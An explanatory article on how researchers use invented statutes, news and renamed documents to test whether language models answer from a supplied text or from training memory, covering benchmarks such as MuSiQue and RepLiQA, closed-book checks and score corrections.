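# Testing language models with invented legal and factual documents

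## What a model remembers and what it reads

A language model can answer a question from what it learned in training or from a document the user has supplied, and a correct answer looks the same either way. To find out which source the model used, researchers write statutes, news reports and company policies about people and places that do not exist, then ask the model questions about these documents.

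Suppose a lawyer pastes the United States Copyright Act of 1909 into a chat window and asks a language model how many categories of work section 5 listed for people applying to register a copyright. The model correctly answers 14, the figure Justice O'Connor gave in the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Feist Publications, Inc. v. Rural Telephone Service Co., Inc.* (1991). It may have found the number in section 5, or it may have produced it from training without using the pasted text, since the Act and the opinion are both on the web.

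Now suppose the lawyer pastes in the Copyright Act of Dorvania, a country invented for this example, and asks the same question. Section 5 of this Act lists 23 categories. No book, judgment or website has given that number for Dorvania, so if the model answers "23", it cannot have learned the answer in training. If it answers "14", it most likely repeated the American figure and ignored the pasted text.

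### Training, context and search

Developers train a language model by running it over an enormous body of text, much of it copied from the web, and adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, until it becomes good at predicting the next word. Facts that appear often enough in the text leave traces in the parameters, and the finished model can state them with no document in front of it. The facts it can state this way are its parametric knowledge, or "memory", though it has no list of sources showing where each fact came from.

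The context is the text that the model receives along with a question, including any documents. Adding a statute to the context does not change the model's parameters. *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge* (Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty, 2024) uses the term "text-grounded prompting" for requests where the user wants an answer based only on the supplied text. Users want this when the text is newer or more authoritative than anything in the training data. For example, a lawyer asking about a statute that Congress amended last month needs an answer based on the amended text rather than the version the model learned.

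Users often do not have the right document. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a collection, puts the passages it finds into the context and has the model answer from them. Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *From RAG to Memory*, describe RAG as the dominant way of giving a model new information. The alternatives have drawbacks because further training on new text tends to erase older knowledge, and direct edits to the parameters have little effect on related facts that should also change.

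An answer is grounded when the source supports its claims and the model drew them from that source. A hallucination is a confident statement that is false or that the available source does not support. Anyone with the text of the 1909 Act can quickly check whether it supports the answer "14". It is much harder to establish whether the model drew the number from the text, because the model would have given the same number from memory. The Dorvanian Act removes most of this difficulty because the model could not have learned the answer, 23, anywhere else.

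### Five sources of an answer

A correct answer can come from memory, a supplied document, a search result, inference or a guess, and often comes from a mixture of these. A search result is also a document, but it is listed separately because a search program chose it. When the answer is wrong, the search may have missed the right passage, or the model may have misread it.

Testers can easily overlook that a model may infer answers from general knowledge. A model can answer yes when asked whether the Dorvanian Act lets an author register a book, even without the text, because copyright statutes usually allow it. Inventing a country prevents the model from relying on knowledge about particular named things, but not from making this kind of inference. *SYNTHWORLDS* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) separates knowledge about particular named things from general knowledge, such as arithmetic or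 the concept of a university.

A model can also answer correctly by guessing. Random guessing gets, on average, half of yes-or-no questions right and a quarter of questions with four options. It works less often on open questions, but it can still succeed. *RECON* (2026), a test of reasoning over long case files, put all 1,604 of its questions to three models without the files and told them to abstain unless they were confident. At least two of the three still answered 190 questions (11.8%) correctly. This count does not separate remembered answers from inferred or lucky ones, but *RECON* dropped all 190 questions regardless.

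### MuSiQue, a question set that stopped needing its documents

Designers who build tests from real facts can prevent models from answering from memory for a while and then fail. In *MuSiQue*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) tried to write questions that a model could answer only by reading several paragraphs and connecting them. They combined simpler questions based on Wikipedia. For example, "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" requires one paragraph that identifies Sam Nujoma as the first president and another that identifies Hifikepunye Pohamba as his successor. The set has about 25,000 questions of two to four steps, each with 20 paragraphs, most of which are distractors.

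Models sometimes answer without reading, so Trivedi and colleagues filtered their questions. They trained models to answer the simple questions with no paragraph attached, and discarded any opening question on which the models came too close to the right answer. They did not apply this filter to the later steps of a chain, partly because another filter already removed some of those. To check the finished set, they trained a model on the questions alone. It had an F1 score of 4.6, compared with 78.0 for people who had the paragraphs.

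F1 gives partial credit for answers that share words with the reference answer. Precision is the share of the model's words that appear in the reference, recall is the share of the reference's words that appear in the model's answer, and

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If the reference is "President Barack Obama" and the model answers "Barack Obama", precision is 1, recall is 2/3 and F1 is 0.8. Researchers average F1 over all the questions and usually multiply by 100. A wrong answer can also get partial credit. If the reference is "University of Toronto", the answer "University of Ottawa" scores 0.67.

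By 2025 this had changed. Gu and colleagues point out that Llama-3.3-70B, a model from Meta, scores over 26% F1 on MuSiQue without any documents. The figure comes from Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, who tested the model on 1,000 of the questions and measured 26.1%. The model's answer matched the reference exactly on 17.6% of the questions. The rest of the score comes from partial overlaps, so the F1 score is not the percentage of questions the model got right.

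In a closed-book run, the model gets the question without the document; in an open-book run, the document is in the context. Llama scored 26.1 closed-book and 48.6 with the best search system that Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues tried. Neither the open-book score nor the 22.5-point gain shows how much is due to reading, because the model may have used the passages to answer some questions it could have answered from memory. The part due to reading could be anywhere from roughly 22.5 points to the full 48.6. On Natural Questions, a set of real user queries, the documents made less difference, raising the score from 54.9 to 63.3 with the best search system.

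Newer models make the problem worse because they can answer more questions from memory. *Hi-Q* (2026), a paper on searching for answers to multi-step questions, tested two OpenAI models on MuSiQue without search results. The small GPT-4o-mini scored 21.7 F1, while the stronger GPT-5 scored 37.6 and got a quarter of the answers exactly right. GPT-5 also frequently filled in intermediate facts that the search had never found. The researchers kept GPT-4o-mini for their main experiments because they could learn little about whether the search worked from a model that can answer without it.

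These scores probably have several causes. The underlying facts are in Wikipedia, which developers use for training. MuSiQue itself has been public since 2021, so its questions and answers may also be in training data, a problem known as contamination. Models can also guess some answers. Asked "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?", a model might correctly answer "pound sterling" just because the name sounds English. The 2021 filter established only that the models of 2021 could not answer certain questions unaided, and later models may be able to.

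### What an invented fact rules out

If a fact did not exist before the test, no training text contained it, so the model cannot have remembered it. A correct answer must come from reading, inference or guessing. A tester can make inference and guessing less likely to succeed by choosing details that general knowledge does not predict, such as 23 categories where the well-known American statute has 14. A closed-book run, in which the model answers without the document, measures how often they still succeed. If the model is almost never right without the document and usually right with it, reading explains the difference.

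Testers can also change a fact about a real thing, which seems easier than inventing one but introduces a knowledge conflict, where the document contradicts the model's parametric knowledge (what it learned in training). Basmov and colleagues compared three versions of the texts for 50 very simple questions. One version agreed with what the models had learned ("Mary Wollstonecraft fought for women's rights"), one contradicted it by giving her a different cause, and one replaced her with an imaginary people, the Zogloxians. All the models, which included GPT-4 and Llama 2, scored perfectly or nearly so on the true texts and almost as well on the imaginary ones. On the contradicting texts, GPT-3.5 scored below 70 F1, and so did GPT-4 with one of its two prompts. These low scores are hard to interpret as a measure of comprehension, because the same models did well on equally simple sentences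 about Zogloxians.

The models' near-perfect scores on the true texts could have come from recall alone, but the imaginary texts showed that they could do about as well by reading. However, each of these texts was a single sentence containing little besides the answer. Results on longer documents have been less reassuring. For *REPLIQA*, Monteiro, Noël and colleagues (2024) had human writers invent articles of around 1,000 words. Every model they compared did worse on these than on TriviaQA, an older question set whose documents come from Wikipedia and the web.

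It is unclear how much of that drop is due to memory, because the two sets differ in more than novelty. Their questions and documents came from different people following different instructions, and one set may be harder. A cleaner comparison needs matched pairs of test items that differ only in the feature being tested, such as whether the names are real or invented. Gu and colleagues introduced a measure called the knowledge advantage gap, which is the score on documents about real things minus the score on matched documents about invented things.

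### Planted entries before language models

Publishers used invented facts to trace copying long before language models existed. Mapmakers drew streets that did not exist, and the 1975 New Columbia Encyclopedia included a biography of Lillian Virginia Mountweazel, an invented photographer of rural mailboxes. Rural Telephone Service, the Kansas company in the *Feist* case, put fictitious people in its phone book. A rival publisher's 1983 directory had 1,309 listings identical to Rural's. Most of these proved little, since two honest directories of the same towns ought to agree, but four were Rural's inventions and could only have come from Rural. The U.S. Supreme Court still ruled for the rival, because names and numbers are facts and copyright does not protect facts. An invented fact can also stop being useful as evidence. Mapmakers made up the town of Agloe, New York, in the 1930s, but somebody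 later built a shop there and named it after the place on the map, so showing Agloe no longer proved that a map was copied. Invented test documents face a similar risk once they are public, because the next model may train on them.

Google ran a version of the test on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, in December 2010. Its engineers made up about 100 nonsense search terms, such as "hiybbprqag", and made an unrelated web page the top Google result for each. About 20 of them then searched for the terms at home, using Microsoft's browser with the Bing toolbar switched on, and clicked the planted results. Search Engine Land's *Google: Bing Is Cheating, Copying Our Search Results* reports that some of the pages began to appear on Bing within two weeks. eWeek's *Microsoft's Bing is Copying Google Web-Search Results* put the number at seven to nine out of 100. Even these few matches showed that information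 had passed from Google to Bing, because Bing had no other reason to connect those words with those pages. The test could not settle whether this counted as copying. eWeek's *Microsoft Bing VP Denies Copying Google Search Results* reports that Microsoft denied copying and said that customers' browsing data was one of more than 1,000 signals in its ranking.

Tests of language models have a natural order. The tester first writes the invented material and checks that models cannot answer the questions without it. The tester then asks the model to use the document, which for a statute means applying its rules to a case. Next, the tester supplies a document that contradicts what the model learned in training, to see which one its answers follow. Adding a search step introduces the search program's errors. Removing the document shows whether the model answers that it has no information about Dorvania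 or makes something up. The last and least controlled test uses a live product. The tester puts an invented page on the open web and waits to see whether an assistant finds it, treats it as true and cites it.

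## Writing the invented material

A tester can create a document that the model does not already know by inventing everything in it, replacing the names in a real document, changing the facts in a real document but keeping the names, or using nonsense words. The table applies all four methods to the fact that section 5 of the United States Copyright Act of 1909 lists 14 categories of work.

| Material | The fact in this form | What it controls for | What can still go wrong |
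|---|---|---|---|
| Wholly invented people and events | Section 5 of Dorvania's Copyright Act, drafted from scratch, lists 23 categories of work. | Memory of names, facts and events | General knowledge may supply the answer, and there is no real version to compare scores with. |
| Real structure with new names | The text of the 1909 Act, with "Dorvania" in place of "United States", lists 14 categories of work. | Memory of names, at the same level of difficulty | The model may recognise the original. |
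| Real document with altered facts | Section 5 of the United States Copyright Act of 1909 lists 23 categories of work. | Recall of the true fact, which now gives a wrong answer | The model may understand the text and reject it. |
| Nonsense words | Section 5 of the Trelk Act lists 23 brones of vimmick. | Knowledge of what the words mean | The text no longer resembles anything that people ask models to read. |

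### Inventing everything, or only the names

A document written from scratch gives the best protection against a model answering from memory, provided that the writer does not unknowingly copy reality. For *NeoQA* (Glockner, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote 15 invented news timelines of ten events each, with articles and questions about them. The researchers checked every name against Wikipedia, but GPT-4o could still retell a real scandal under new names, and a model that knew the real one could then predict what happened next. So at each step GPT-4o proposed several mutually exclusive next events, and one was picked at random. For example, one timeline follows a sourcing scandal at a company called Amber Glaze Delights. In one event that was not picked, the company suspended its operations for an internal audit.

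Common sense and physics still apply in these timelines, so a model can infer some things without reading them. A low score is also hard to interpret, because the questions may be difficult.

A tester who replaces the names in a real document can compare a model's results on the invented version with its results on the original. For *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, such as the Apollo program, and wrote 12 questions about each. They then made ten invented versions of each introduction by replacing the names, numbers and dates. *SYNTHWORLDS*, by Gu and colleagues, also relies on renaming.

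All nine models that Tighidet and colleagues tested did worse on the invented versions. The most accurate, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, fell from 95.67% to 92.30%. But when a model failed a reasoning question about an invented version, it gave the answer from the real document only 1.0% to 3.2% of the time. Familiar names seem to help models reason in some way other than by letting them recall the real facts, but the researchers have not identified how.

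They also tried replacing only some of the names and numbers. Accuracy fell as the share replaced approached half, then partly recovered as it approached 100%. A half-renamed document contains false statements about things in the model's training data, which creates a knowledge conflict. Testers who rename should therefore replace every name. They should change the numbers too, because a model that recognises the wording of the 1909 Act under a Dorvanian title can still answer "14" from memory.

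Nonsense words also remove the clues that ordinary words give. A model cannot use what it knows about copyright to guess how many "brones of vimmick" an Act lists. But few users need a model to read such a sentence, and a model that fails on it may not fail on a real statute. Coined words are more useful as names in otherwise normal sentences, such as "Zorg is a stew," which Basmov and colleagues use.

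### Imaginary facts instead of false ones

Basmov and colleagues argue for using imaginary facts rather than false ones. Earlier researchers had often altered a real fact and checked whether the model's answer changed with it. If the text says Mary Wollstonecraft campaigned for immigrants' rights and the model answers "immigrants' rights", the model has clearly used the text. If it answers "women's rights" or declines to answer, the tester cannot tell whether it misread the sentence or whether prior knowledge interfered with its answer. Imaginary texts avoid this problem because the model has no prior knowledge that could contradict them.

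Basmov and colleagues credit the basic idea to a 2015 reading test by Karl Moritz Hermann and others, who replaced names with abstract markers so that world knowledge would not help. As far as Basmov's group knows, though, it was the first to use imaginary material to keep knowledge conflicts out of tests of current language models.

With memory ruled out as a source of answers, the researchers could test understanding of grammar. They rewrote each of their 50 imaginary sentences, such as the one in which the Zogloxians fought for women's rights, in five ways so that it no longer answered the question. One version negated the statement, another called it unlikely, and a third used a modal verb ("might have fought"). The last two were conditionals, one with the original statement in the "if" clause and the other with it in the "would" clause. The question was still "What did the Zogloxians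 fight for?", but the correct response was now "None".

The researchers tested two versions of GPT-3.5, along with GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mixtral. All of them scored almost perfectly on the simple statements, and all except Mixtral did fairly well with plain negation. Most did much worse when the text described the claim as unlikely. Every model's score dropped sharply on conditionals and modal verbs, especially modal verbs. For example, given a sentence about what the Zogloxians would have fought for in a progressive society, ChatGPT answered "Women's rights". In about 95% of its errors on the rewritten sentences, ChatGPT likewise answered as if the qualifying words were absent. Telling the models to rely only on the text raised their scores but did not remove the problem.

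The scoring was strict. In the main runs, a model had to copy words from the text or reply "None", so it could not answer "possibly women's rights", as a careful person might. The researchers also ran the test without this restriction and saw the same trends, but "None" was still the only correct answer. The models all date from 2023, and newer ones may do better. The result still matters for invented statutes because statutes are full of conditions and exceptions, and a test document made only of unqualified statements would leave out the sentences that these models misread.

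### RepLiQA, a large set written by people

Tests built on single sentences do not show whether a model can find a fact in a long document. For *REPLIQA*, Monteiro and colleagues, most of them at the software company ServiceNow, paid a data company to produce realistic documents. Its 80 to 90 writers, all in India, invented 17,954 documents on 17 topics, including local news, company policies, incident reports and regional folklore. Each document has five questions, making 89,770 in total.

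For each document, the company had one person write the text, a second write questions after seeing only an automatic summary, and a third answer them from the full text and mark the paragraph that contained the answer. The question writers did not see the full text because Monteiro and colleagues wanted some questions that the document could not answer. About a fifth of the questions are of this kind, and the correct response to them is "UNANSWERABLE".

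The prompts told models to give this response when they could not find an answer. The six models the researchers examined on this point gave it more often with the document than without it, but they still tended to make up answers.

Unanswerable questions produced this way vary in difficulty, since some ask about things the document never mentions. Glockner and colleagues made theirs by slightly altering answerable questions. In the Amber Glaze Delights timeline, a blogger questions whether a certification program is robust enough. One altered question asks what she questioned about the program's cost, which contradicts the articles. Another asks what she questioned about its ability to address exploitative labour, which the articles do not confirm. A model that only matches keywords will pick an answer to either question. Glockner and colleagues found that models had trouble noticing such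 mismatches.

Monteiro and colleagues also planned for models eventually training on their documents. They divided the set into five parts and released the first on June 12, 2024, the second on December 9, 2024, and the others in February, April and June 2025, so that a tester could choose a part released after a model's training ended. They treated the first part as possibly leaked even before its release, because they had sent it to commercial models for their own experiments in late May 2024. All five parts have been public since June 2025, so the schedule no longer protects tests of models trained after that.

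The researchers tested 18 models on the first part and compared the results with those on the older TriviaQA benchmark. Their main measure was recall, one of the two parts of the F1 score. The table shows the scores of four models that were given the documents along with the questions.

| Model | TriviaQA recall | RepLiQA recall | RepLiQA precision | RepLiQA F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.8 | 60.9 | 70.7 | 61.9 |
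| Mistral Large | 86.8 | 72.3 | 39.0 | 46.3 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 75.4 | 66.5 | 55.4 | 55.4 |
| Command R Plus | 86.5 | 46.4 | 60.3 | 48.8 |

Monteiro and colleagues took the lower recall on *REPLIQA* as a sign that models rely on memory more than on the document. Some of the drop probably comes from the scoring. The prompt asked for the shortest possible answer, while many of the reference answers are full sentences. One is a 21-word sentence about a Dr. Moreno's view that too little sleep makes people more likely to develop disorders like anxiety and depression. A model that replied "a higher risk of depression and anxiety" would be right, but it would repeat only a few of those 21 words, so its recall would be below 30%. Wordy models therefore have an advantage. Mistral Large had the best recall of all 18 models, but GPT-4o had the best F1, which also penalises unnecessary words.

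Removing the documents gives clearer evidence about memory, because it allows a model's scores with and without them to be compared on the same questions. GPT-4o hardly needed the documents for TriviaQA, where its recall was 93.0 without them and 86.8 with them. On the *REPLIQA* questions that the documents could answer, its recall without them was only 8.6.

### Invented facts and famous fiction

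Fictional details can already be in a model's training data. For example, models have been trained on text that says Superman grew up in the fictional town of Smallville, Kansas. If a tester uses Smallville in an invented document, the model can draw on memorized information, which the invention was supposed to prevent. Folklore causes the same problem. One *REPLIQA* question asks what the banshee is an omen of, and GPT-3.5 correctly answered "death" without the document, because the banshee belongs to real Irish and Scottish folklore.

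Models also represent statements with invented names differently from statements drawn from well-known fiction. In November 2025 researchers tested 16 language models on statements about where cities are, what drugs treat and what words mean. Some statements were true, some were false, some contained names that a program had generated and that did not turn up in a web search, and some came from well-known fiction, such as "Smallville is located in Kansas". The researchers compared each model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes a statement. For cities, statements with invented names lay close to the true ones, at an average distance of 0.58, while statements from well-known fiction lay about four times as far away, at 2.28.

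The researchers then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads these activations, to separate true statements from all others. They retrained it after relabelling either the coined statements or the famous fiction as true, and counted how many of its classifications changed.

| Subject | Verdicts changed by coined names | Verdicts changed by famous fiction |
|---|---|---|
| City locations | 5% | 1% |
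| Drug uses | 12% | 1% |
| Word definitions | 41% | 9% |

The famous fiction had little effect because the models already represented it separately from fact. The coined statements resembled facts, so the probe's boundary had to move to include them. In a later round with 21 models, the researchers kept the probe and added a test based on prompts. When prompted to accept a batch of coined statements as true, the models often stopped accepting more than half of the true statements they had previously accepted. Famous fiction generally had a smaller effect.

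These experiments measured how models judge statements, not how they read documents, but they give testers a second reason to avoid famous fiction. Besides remembering the answer, a model may treat the document as a story, whereas a user who pastes in a statute or company policy wants the model to treat it as fact.

### Errors of construction

An invented document can fail as a test even when every fact in it is new, most often because the model can guess an answer from the type of document. The *REPLIQA* question about Dr. Moreno is how lack of sleep affects mental health. GPT-3.5 had no information about this Dr. Moreno, but it mentioned depression and anxiety because an article on sleep would probably mention them. A test writer can find such questions by checking whether a model answers them correctly without the document, and can replace them with questions about details that could easily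 have been different, such as how many patients Dr. Moreno studied.

Questions with few possible answers are even easier to guess. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) tests how AI agents and people search document collections. The researchers asked six models to guess the answers without seeing any documents. Random guessing on yes-or-no and other two-option questions would have produced correct answers to about 3% of all the questions. The models got more than half of these two-option questions right, which the researchers attributed to knowledge from training.

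Adding more answer options does not fully solve the problem of guessing. Glockner and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo four-option news quizzes about events after its training, and it still scored above the 25% expected from random guessing, probably because it could rule out some options using common sense. Testers can make the wrong options as plausible as the right one or ask open questions instead.

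A name can also give an answer away. For example, "Billy Giles" suggests Britain, so a model asked about currency may guess the pound. To check, a tester can give the character a name from another country and ask the question again without the document. If the model's guess changes, the name was a clue, and the tester can choose one that points away from the correct answer.

Sometimes a question contains its own answer. One in *REPLIQA* asks what act Simon, winner of an award for the most pogo-stick jumps in a minute, presented at a warm-up event. The answer is pogo-stick jumping. The instructions to the question writers made this mistake more likely because they required each question to include enough detail to identify its document. A system that has to search a whole collection needs that detail, but it should be unrelated to the answer. "What act did Simon present at the warm-up event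 in Calder Square?" would identify the document without mentioning a pogo stick.

Invented names sometimes turn out to be real. The company that produced *REPLIQA* looked up its names online and in databases. Glockner and colleagues used Wikipedia, which covers famous people and places but not most small firms and private individuals. Tighidet and colleagues searched both Wikipedia and the wider web. If a model adds details that appear nowhere in the document, the tester may have overlooked a real name. The model may also have made the details up, so the tester has to check them too. A tester who replaces a name has to change it everywhere, along with any related words. If Dorvania becomes Keldria, the Dorvanian parliament must become the Keldrian parliament.

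Contradictions tend to appear when a writer or a program changes one number but not another that depends on it. If a document reports 14 casualties, nine injured and five dead, changing only the 14 makes the total wrong. Tighidet and colleagues wrote rules for each document to prevent this. Some rules made parts add up to their total, others kept dates in order, and others kept values within a believable range, for example by ruling out a lifespan of 800 years. A program then chose new numbers that satisfied all the rules.

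In a long invented story, the facts behind a question may contradict each other, leaving the question with two answers or none. Glockner and colleagues looked for faulty questions by giving GPT-4o only the sentences that were supposed to support each answer. They removed all 1,122 questions it got wrong, 42.5% of the total. Three people then checked 350 of the remaining test items, and the majority agreed with the official answer 94% of the time. But the filter may also have removed sound questions that were too hard for GPT-4o, which would make the test easier, at least for GPT-4o.

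Clerical mistakes can look just like contradictions. In nine consecutive *REPLIQA* documents, the questions were shifted by one place, so that the last question for one document was about the next. A model that correctly replied "UNANSWERABLE" to such a question would have been marked wrong against the official answer. Monteiro and colleagues found the error and corrected it by hand.

Using a language model to write the documents carries a different risk. If a model writes hundreds of news stories from the same instructions, it may reuse plots and phrases, and another model may then guess what a story contains. People hired to write the documents may also use a language model. The company behind *REPLIQA* told Monteiro and colleagues that its writers had not used one, but 25 of the documents end with a note such as "No conclusion provided as requested." Another 130 contain unfilled blanks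 such as "[Your Company]". The notes look like a chatbot's replies to instructions, although the blanks could also come from an ordinary template. The researchers ran a program that detects machine-written text on the whole set, but considered the results too preliminary to settle the matter.

Searching for square brackets and phrases such as "as requested" finds the obvious leftovers, but making the documents less alike takes more work. Glockner and colleagues used their random draws to vary the plots and had GPT-4o write the articles in four styles (progressive, conservative, objective and sensational). Tighidet and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 draft their questions, answers and replacement rules, then asked 15 colleagues to check every draft. The checkers had to intervene on almost half of the question-and-answer pairs, and the whole job took about 200 hours, or two hours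 per document.

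## Checking that the answers were not already known

To check that a model cannot already answer the questions about an invented document, a tester compares a closed-book run with an open-book run.

### Running the test twice

For the Dorvanian Copyright Act, the procedure would be as follows.

1. The tester writes the questions, the reference answers and the scoring rules before any model sees them.
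2. For the closed-book run, the tester puts each question to the model in a new conversation, with no document and with web search off. The question has to name the Act. If it says "according to the text above", the model may decline to answer simply because there is no text above.
3. For the open-book run, the tester adds the Act and keeps everything else the same, including the model version and the answer format.
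4. The tester scores both runs in the same way and records the result for each question, not just the totals.
5. The tester replaces any question that the model answered closed-book, then repeats both runs.

The separate results matter because totals do not show which answers came from the document. According to the survey *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (2026), a tester can credit the evidence for a correct answer only if the model could not answer correctly without that evidence and adding it changed the answer.

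The tester also has to decide whether to encourage guessing in the closed-book run. *RECON* discouraged it, while *Learning to Learn from Context* (Wu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) told the model to answer from memory as best it could. Encouraging guesses is safer for finding weak questions, because a model that declines to answer in the closed-book run may still guess in the open-book run if it fails to find the right passage.

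Asking a question only once can fail to show that a model occasionally guesses the answer. *RECON* dropped a question if at least two of three models got it right. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation*, asked a model three times and dropped the question if any answer was right. *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* (2026), a test on past versions of French tax law, was much stricter and dropped a question if any of eleven models gave the correct value in any of four attempts.

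Suppose every attempt at a question has an independent one-in-ten chance of success. The *RECON* rule would remove that question about 3% of the time, three attempts by one model would remove it 27% of the time, and the French rule, with 44 attempts, would remove it 99% of the time. But the French rule works only for open questions. On a question with four options, 44 random guesses would almost certainly include the right one, so the rule would discard nearly the whole test.

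Filtering also makes the closed-book score look lower than it is. If the tester removes every question that a model got right, the model's score on the remaining questions in that run is necessarily zero. Some of those questions may remain only because the model guessed wrong that time, so the tester needs a new closed-book run to measure the true rate.

### A rule for accepting questions

Some questions need a paragraph as an answer rather than a single number. A grader can score such an answer against a rubric, which lists what a good answer should contain or do. Wu and colleagues used rubrics to select training material for a model. They had a model rewrite 3,515 public documents by changing the names and numbers, renumbering the sections and shuffling the lists. The model then wrote questions about the new versions, with at least seven rubric items per question.

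Another model answered each question with and without the rewritten document, and a judge model worked out the share of rubric items that each answer met. Wu and colleagues accepted a question only if it satisfied three conditions:

- The pass rate with the document was at least 0.60.
- The pass rate without the document was at most 0.30.
- The difference between the two was at least 0.40.

The first condition removes questions that the model cannot answer well even with the document, and the second removes those it can largely answer from memory. The third removes borderline questions, where the document improves the score too little. For example, if the model meets six of ten rubric items with the document and three without it, the question satisfies the first two conditions, but the difference is only 0.30.

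The closed-book rate does not have to be zero, because some rubric items do not depend on the document's facts. A rubric may require an answer in one sentence, in a particular character's voice, or without invented details, and a model can meet all of these requirements without the document. A question with one short factual answer has no such items, so the tester should expect a closed-book rate close to zero for it.

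Of the generated questions, 32.5% failed the check. For each of these, Wu and colleagues gave the generator the same document and the reason for the rejection, had it try again, and discarded the question if the second version also failed. The 32.5% includes questions that the model answered badly when given the document, so it does not measure memory alone.

It is less clear how much the check improved the training material. Wu and colleagues trained one copy of a model on 3,000 accepted questions and another on 3,000 unchecked ones. The first copy scored 19.17% on CL-bench, a test of learning from supplied documents, and the second scored 17.75%. CL-bench has 1,899 tasks, so this difference could easily be due to chance.

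There is better evidence that rewriting the documents changed how the model worked. Wu and colleagues compared questions about rewritten documents with questions about 320 documents in their original form. The model reasoned for a median of 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) on the rewritten documents and 2,600 on the originals. In one case, it stated the author and date of RFC 6979, an internet standard from 2013, before checking the title page. Without the document, it still met every content item in the rubric. It met only 17% on a question about a rewritten standard without the document, but the two questions were different, so comparing them does not measure the effect of rewriting.

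### Correcting a score for what the model knew

A tester who wants to compare invented documents with real ones cannot remove every question the model already knows, but can correct the score. Suppose the model knows a share *k* of the answers closed-book. With the document, it gets all of these right again, plus a share *r* of the others. Its open-book score is then *k* + (1 − *k*) × *r*. Solving for *r* gives the share of unknown answers that the model got from the document:

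*r* = (open-book score − closed-book score) / (1 − closed-book score)

The numbers in the following example are made up. A model answers 200 questions about invented facts and 200 matched questions about real ones.

| | Invented facts | Real facts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct closed-book | 6 (3%) | 116 (58%) |
| Correct open-book | 164 (82%) | 180 (90%) |
| Not known closed-book | 194 | 84 |
| Gained with the document | 158 | 64 |
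| Corrected score | 81% | 76% |

The model's raw score was eight points higher on the real documents than on the invented ones because it already knew more than half of the answers in the real documents. After correcting for this knowledge, its score was five points lower on the real documents, so it read them slightly worse.

Teachers have used the same calculation to measure learning. In *Lessons From the Physics-Education Reform Effort*, Hake describes a class that scored 44% before a physics course and 63% after it. The class gained 19 of a possible 56 points, a "normalized gain" of 0.34. *Quantifying Prior Dominance in RAG Systems* (2026) similarly calculates the share of a model's uncertainty about an answer that the context removes. This can detect when a document makes the model more confident in the right answer, even if the answer stays the same.

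The formula assumes that a model given the document still correctly answers every question it got right closed-book. This is not always true. GPT-4o's TriviaQA recall fell from 93.0 closed-book to 86.8 with the documents, which would give a corrected score of about −89%.

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) shows that the assumption can fail badly. The researchers gave six models questions from BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, and counted a question as answered if any of four attempts was right. With no search tool, the models answered 26.1% of the questions on average. When the researchers added a search tool but removed every document that supported the right answer, the average fell to 6.2%, and one model, MiniMax M2.5, fell from 44.5% to 8.0%. Searching through irrelevant and misleading documents had made the models fail on questions they could answer from memory.

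A document that contains the right answer should do much less harm, but even a small loss can change the result. Suppose the model in the made-up example loses five of the 116 real answers it could give without a document. To reach 180 correct open-book answers, it must then get 69 of the other 84 questions right, which is 82%, and the apparent difference in reading disappears.

The tester can avoid this problem by taking the questions that the model missed closed-book and counting how many it got right open-book. Even then, the 84 real questions that the model did not know may be harder than average, so it is fairer to compare them with their invented versions than with all 200.

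### How much 200 questions can show

For a score *p* on *n* questions, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). A score of 82% on 200 questions has a margin of about ±5 points. The corrected scores in the example, based on 194 and 84 questions, have margins of about ±5 and ±9 points. The five-point difference between them could be due to chance, so a real experiment with these results would not show that the model reads real documents worse.

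The formula wrongly gives a margin of zero when the model answers none of the 200 questions closed-book. A model with a true success rate of 1.5% would still miss all 200 about 5% of the time (0.985^200), so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1.5%. A quick way to estimate this upper bound is to divide 3 by the number of questions.

These calculations treat the questions as independent, but questions about the same document are not. A model that misreads one table may get every question about it wrong. Tighidet and colleagues accounted for this by bootstrapping whole documents. They repeatedly drew documents at random from the set, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the result each time. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the names and numbers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 7.8 points lower on the invented versions, with a 95% interval of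 5.0 to 10.8.

### Making leakage-free versions of older tests

Liu and colleagues used closed-book checks to make new versions of older RAG tests. They say a test has "knowledge leakage" if models can answer its questions without retrieving anything. They started with 74 questions from HotpotQA, 70 from 2WikiMultihopQA and 100 from QASC, all of which require a model to combine several facts.

For each question, GPT-4o-mini mapped the chain of facts leading to the answer and replaced the names with invented ones of the same type. For example, a question about the nationality of the lead singer of Hurlingham Reggae Band became one about the lead singer of Mellow Vibes Harmony, and the answer changed from "Italian-Scottish" to "Galician-Welsh". The researchers' program checked that the chain had kept its structure, then asked the new question three times without documents. If any answer was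 right, the program tried different names.

Liu and colleagues tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on both versions. The table shows their HotpotQA results, with the correction formula applied in the last column.

| Model and version | Without documents | With the right documents | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, original | 50.0% | 83.8% | 68% |
| GPT-5, renamed | 1.4% | 43.2% | 42% |
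| Claude Sonnet 4.5, original | 45.9% | 93.2% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, renamed | 13.5% | 73.0% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, original | 31.1% | 81.1% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, renamed | 4.1% | 51.4% | 49% |

Renaming greatly reduced the closed-book scores. The paper's abstract reports a reduction of 78% or more, but Claude's score fell by only 71% on HotpotQA and 67% on 2WikiMultihopQA. Some leakage probably remained because GPT-4o-mini built the new tests, and stronger models can guess answers that it cannot.

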